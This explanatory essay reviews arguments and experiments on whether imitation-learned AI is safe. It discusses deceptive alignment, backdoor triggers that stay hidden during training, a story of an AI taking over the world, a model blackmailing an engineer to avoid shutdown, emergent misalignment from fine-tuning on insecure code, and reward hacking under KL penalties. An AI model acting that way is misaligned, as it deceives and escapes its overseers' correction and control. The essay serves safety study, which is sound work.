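Yudkowsky's Rational Subroutine Argument (2023) is that a learner able to simulate a person planning must itself be able to plan, and that its planning part will discover the advantages of controlling people. Cohen and Hutter answer that human planning is a bit lazy, and an imitator needs to reproduce only that. More basically, a planner takes a goal, a set of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. Working out which emails a person would send to get computers built does not send the emails or build the computers. This reply succeeds without relying on matching or generalisation, because the argument leaves out the step from making a plan to carrying it out. However, the learner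 can still plan, and later training on a reward could put that ability to other uses.

The Deceptive Alignment Argument is harder to answer. Cohen and Hutter adapt it from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, which mainly concerned reinforcement learning. A subagent with a long-term goal might imitate humans during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursue its goal once people deploy the network. Cohen and Hutter first reply that the subagent would need beliefs that predicting humans doesn't require, such as that it will still exist after the next training update. They also reply that the network must already contain a part that works out what a human would do. During training the subagent only approves that part's output, which is trivial, so training should replace the subagent with something simpler or more useful.

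They admit that the second reply isn't conclusive, since it depends on the network's architecture and on how strongly training favours the replacement. In a large network with spare capacity, removing an idle subagent might hardly improve accuracy. The mathematics of matching can't settle the question, because networks with and without the subagent can behave identically throughout training. The replies make deception less likely but don't rule it out, and Hubinger and co-authors had claimed only that it might happen.

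The discussion so far concerns supervised learners, which predict one action at a time. GAIL and AIRL train their policies by reinforcement learning on whole trips, so the policies learn how their actions change the world and affect later rewards. This weakens the claim that a subagent has no use for a model of the outside world. Cohen and Hutter consider long-term reinforcement learners dangerous because people train them to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible. Adversarial imitation is an intermediate case because it uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to be human-like. Their basic argument still applies to it, but some of their replies don't.

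### Unlikely explanations of the demonstrations

Two of the other arguments concern how the learner explains its data. In his 2016 Cartesian Demon Argument, Christiano claims that a good predictor has to consider many explanations, including strange ones. One is that intelligent beings elsewhere suspect that someone is simulating them, and broadcast data that happen to match human behaviour. A predictor that took this seriously would also reproduce the beings' deliberate "mistakes", timed to bring about an AI that serves them.

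Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick our world by luck from a range of important and exploitable worlds. It is simpler to suppose that the predictor's data come directly from that range, because this leaves out the beings. If the version with the beings were simpler, people ought to believe it about their own lives. The reply makes the argument much less plausible but doesn't refute it, because nobody has calculated how long either explanation would be as a program. Both fit the data perfectly, so the dispute is only about which one a learner would select. Christiano claims only that the argument may be correct for the systems people will build.

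The Character Destiny Argument comes from a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen. In it, a learner trained on human text starts to treat its own recent output as the origin story of a superintelligent AI, and continues that story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely unless somebody deliberately starts such a story. Even then, the learner would be imitating a human author, and no human author can write a plan for world takeover that would work.

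The second point is convincing for learners that stay within human ability. The first looks weaker given an experiment by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios in which an AI assistant had to choose between a good action and a tempting bad one. For most of the scenarios, they also wrote thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations and added them to some models' training data, where they made up about 1% of the total. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

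| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios with added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The documents about bad AIs had a small effect that didn't extend to the other scenarios, but the results support a mild version of Branwen's premise that exposure to text about AIs affects how a model acts when told it is an AI. Choosing between two written options is very different from taking over the world, but the reply still has to explain why networks wouldn't generalise in this way, and "the text comes from humans" is not a sufficient explanation.

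### A planner with slightly different goals

The remaining argument comes from Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). A flexible learner that prefers simple explanations should imitate human decisions by approximating the process behind them, which involves planning. Because the approximation won't be exact, the learner may become a planner that has different goals from the human's and seeks power or resources to achieve them. In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited time ahead, but the learner infers a planner with no such limit.

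Suppose the gardener thinks only about the current trip, while the robot has learned to plan ten trips ahead. In the garden used for the recordings, both take the direct route every time, so no discriminator can separate them. In a second garden, a hedge blocks a short cut. Cutting a gap takes an hour and saves 12 minutes on each trip. The gardener leaves the hedge alone, but the robot cuts it because the gap will save two hours over ten trips, which is more than the hour spent cutting.

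Cohen and Hutter answer a more extreme version, which they call the Simplicity of Optimality Argument. It holds that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so the learner adopts the first and takes over the world to guarantee X. They reply that no human has ever acted optimally in that sense, and that a learner clever enough to take over the world would notice the difference. A model that imitated humans in most situations and planned optimally in a few would also be needlessly complicated.

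This succeeds against the extreme version, partly because the learner must match the demonstrations, which contradict that version. It doesn't answer the original post, whose argument requires only an error that the demonstrations don't reveal, such as the robot's longer horizon. Whether networks make such errors, and how much harm the errors do, depends on how the networks generalise, and Krueger was very uncertain about this. The post also suggests that the errors may be harmless, and that engineers could restrict learners to models that don't plan.

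### What the discriminator cannot see

A commenter on Krueger's post proposes a more exact safety claim, that no discriminator from a given class, with given information, can tell the imitation from the human on a given distribution of situations. Adversarial training aims at this fairly directly. If the human accepts correction from overseers and the imitator wouldn't, their actions will differ and the discriminator can detect the difference. For instance, even a simple discriminator should recognise that a person who could seize an AI laboratory by force wouldn't do it. The commenter accepts that less obvious plans would be harder to catch, and that someone would still have to show that the discriminator generalises to new situations.

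Krueger answered that nobody is likely to achieve indistinguishable imitation on a deadline, and that the post was about systems people might build. The two positions are compatible, because the reply to the post describes what would follow mathematically from a match, while Krueger's doubts concern what networks learn when the match is imperfect.

The same reply admits that a discriminator has no access to the imitator's internal states, so it can't detect, for example, whether the imitator receives random numbers from outside or calculates numbers that only look random. More seriously, a policy may contain a rule that never operates during training. Suppose a robot misbehaves only when it reads one particular 40-digit binary number, and each training step shows it a random one. Over 75 million steps, the number GAIL used on Humanoid, the chance that the trigger appears at least once is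 about 0.007%. Such rules are easy to create on purpose. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report models that misbehaved only when a trigger, such as a specific word, appeared in the user's message.

The commenter proposes letting the discriminator inspect the network's internal states, arguing that recognising a harmful plan is no harder than devising it. That argument is plausible but unproved, and ordinary adversarial training couldn't use the remedy directly. The demonstrations don't record the human's internal states, so a discriminator that received the network's could identify the imitator by their presence alone.

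Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a related limit on training a system to report its beliefs honestly. Suppose people ask the robot whether it has damaged any flowers, and check its answers with a camera. One robot reports what it believes, and another reports what the camera will show. While the camera works, both give the same answers and get the same feedback. Their answers differ only when it fails, for example when snow covers the lens. The paper shows that no feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce the honest robot, even if the feedback is always correct during training.

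The same reasoning applies to a discriminator's score, which is also feedback on behaviour. The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't estimate how often training produces the dishonest kind, which depends on how networks generalise. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, address the wider problem of predicting an agent in a new environment from its behaviour alone. They derive bounds on how accurate such predictions can be, assuming that a model of the world guides the agent's actions.

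### Demonstrations outside the training distribution

Recent experiments with language models provide some evidence on generalisation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas that each gave it an unethical way to pursue a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of cases.

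They then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 demonstrations in which an assistant turned down very similar temptations. The feature "gives in" therefore totalled zero across the demonstrations, and a learner that matched that total in the tests would never have misbehaved. The model's rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When the demonstrations also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data of that kind reduced it to about 1%.

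Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits. Training on a different dataset, in which the assistant advised users who faced dilemmas, worked just as well on the tests with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and gave better results on the audits. Kutasov and colleagues believe that where safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model relies on what it learned from ordinary text and treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, which is close to Branwen's premise.

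The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so it isn't a direct test of adversarial imitation. A discriminator could have scored both the model's actions and its stated reasons in any dilemma the model practised. It couldn't have done this in situations missing from training, which is where the audits found problems.

Training on demonstrations can also change behaviour that the demonstrations don't cover. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. As expected, it then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as recommending that AIs enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions, and the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after the same fine-tuning. The same code had no similar effect when the user in the examples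 explicitly asked for insecure code, for a purpose such as teaching, so comparing the code alone would not have predicted which models would give misaligned answers.

### Staying close to an uncertain imitator

After training a language model to imitate, developers usually train it further on a reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty constrains the model less than it appears to.

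The penalty is KL(learner ‖ imitator). If the imitator behaved exactly like the gardener, a finite penalty would mean the learner never does anything the gardener never does. But training an imitator only makes KL(gardener ‖ imitator) small, and that can be as low as 0.01 even if the imitator crosses the flower bed on one trip in 100 and the gardener never does. A learner that copied this imitator would cross as often without penalty.

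Reward-seeking makes this worse. Suppose that in a new garden the imitator assigns 99% probability to the gardener never crossing the bed and 1% to the gardener always crossing it. A robot that crosses on its first trip adds log 100, or about 4.6, to its divergence from the imitator. Because the imitator predicts each trip from the ones before, it then assigns probability 1 to crossing on every later trip, so a thousand crossings have the same total divergence as one.

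Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this to an ideal imitator that considers every program that could predict the expert, and gives a program of n bits an initial weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Take a simple event E that has never happened. Each program has a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens, and afterwards predicts a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. The twin is longer by at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

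bits. K is the length of the shortest program that specifies something, U is the function that adds up the reward, v is the amount of reward the policy has to beat, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. No data from before E can distinguish the twins from the originals, so the twins keep at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. Once E happens, the learner can follow the reward-seeking policy for the rest of its life with a total divergence of at most Δ bits. If Δ is 20, the twins' share is about one in a million and the total is at most 14 in the units used above.

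This holds however safe the expert is, and more demonstrations help very little. Adding demonstrations makes the simplest event that hasn't happened yet more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. The theorem is purely mathematical, and its relevance depends on whether real networks are as open-minded in new situations as the ideal imitator. AIRL compares the learner with the demonstrations rather than with an imitator, but its discriminator also has to guess in situations that the demonstrations leave out.

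To look for the effect in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a model to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, served as both the student and the imitator. The teacher's reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. They limited the total divergence in each conversation to 10 or 20.

With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which the imitator predicted more of them. With a limit of 10, the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 judged the imitator's conversations better than the trained teacher's in 89% of comparisons with the limit of 20 and 85% with the limit of 10.

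A divergence of 10 corresponds roughly to behaviour seen in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human teachers would respond to a student with repeated silence, so the model had probably moved further from human behaviour than the limit suggested. The evidence is modest, with three usable runs at each limit. Silence is also simple to describe whether or not it earns the most reward, so the experiment didn't test the theorem's claim that reward-seeking policies are simple to describe.

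Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the divergence from the cautious imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which asks for help when its leading models of the expert disagree. If the true expert is among those models, a limit on the divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on the divergence from the expert. In the new garden, the robot would ask the gardener to make the first trip instead of exploiting the 1% chance. They call the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody yet knows a practical way to compute such an imitator for a large model.

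Even a perfect rule requiring human-like behaviour would limit what the machine can achieve. People can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if no human would have thought of the steps that led to it, so rewarding such results may take the machine further beyond human ability than the rule would allow. A less restrictive approach would apply the penalty at several scales, for example to a summary of the conversation as well as to each word. A summary describing repeated silences might be very unlikely even if each silence is likely after the ones before it. The approach would work only if the model also gave that summary a low probability.
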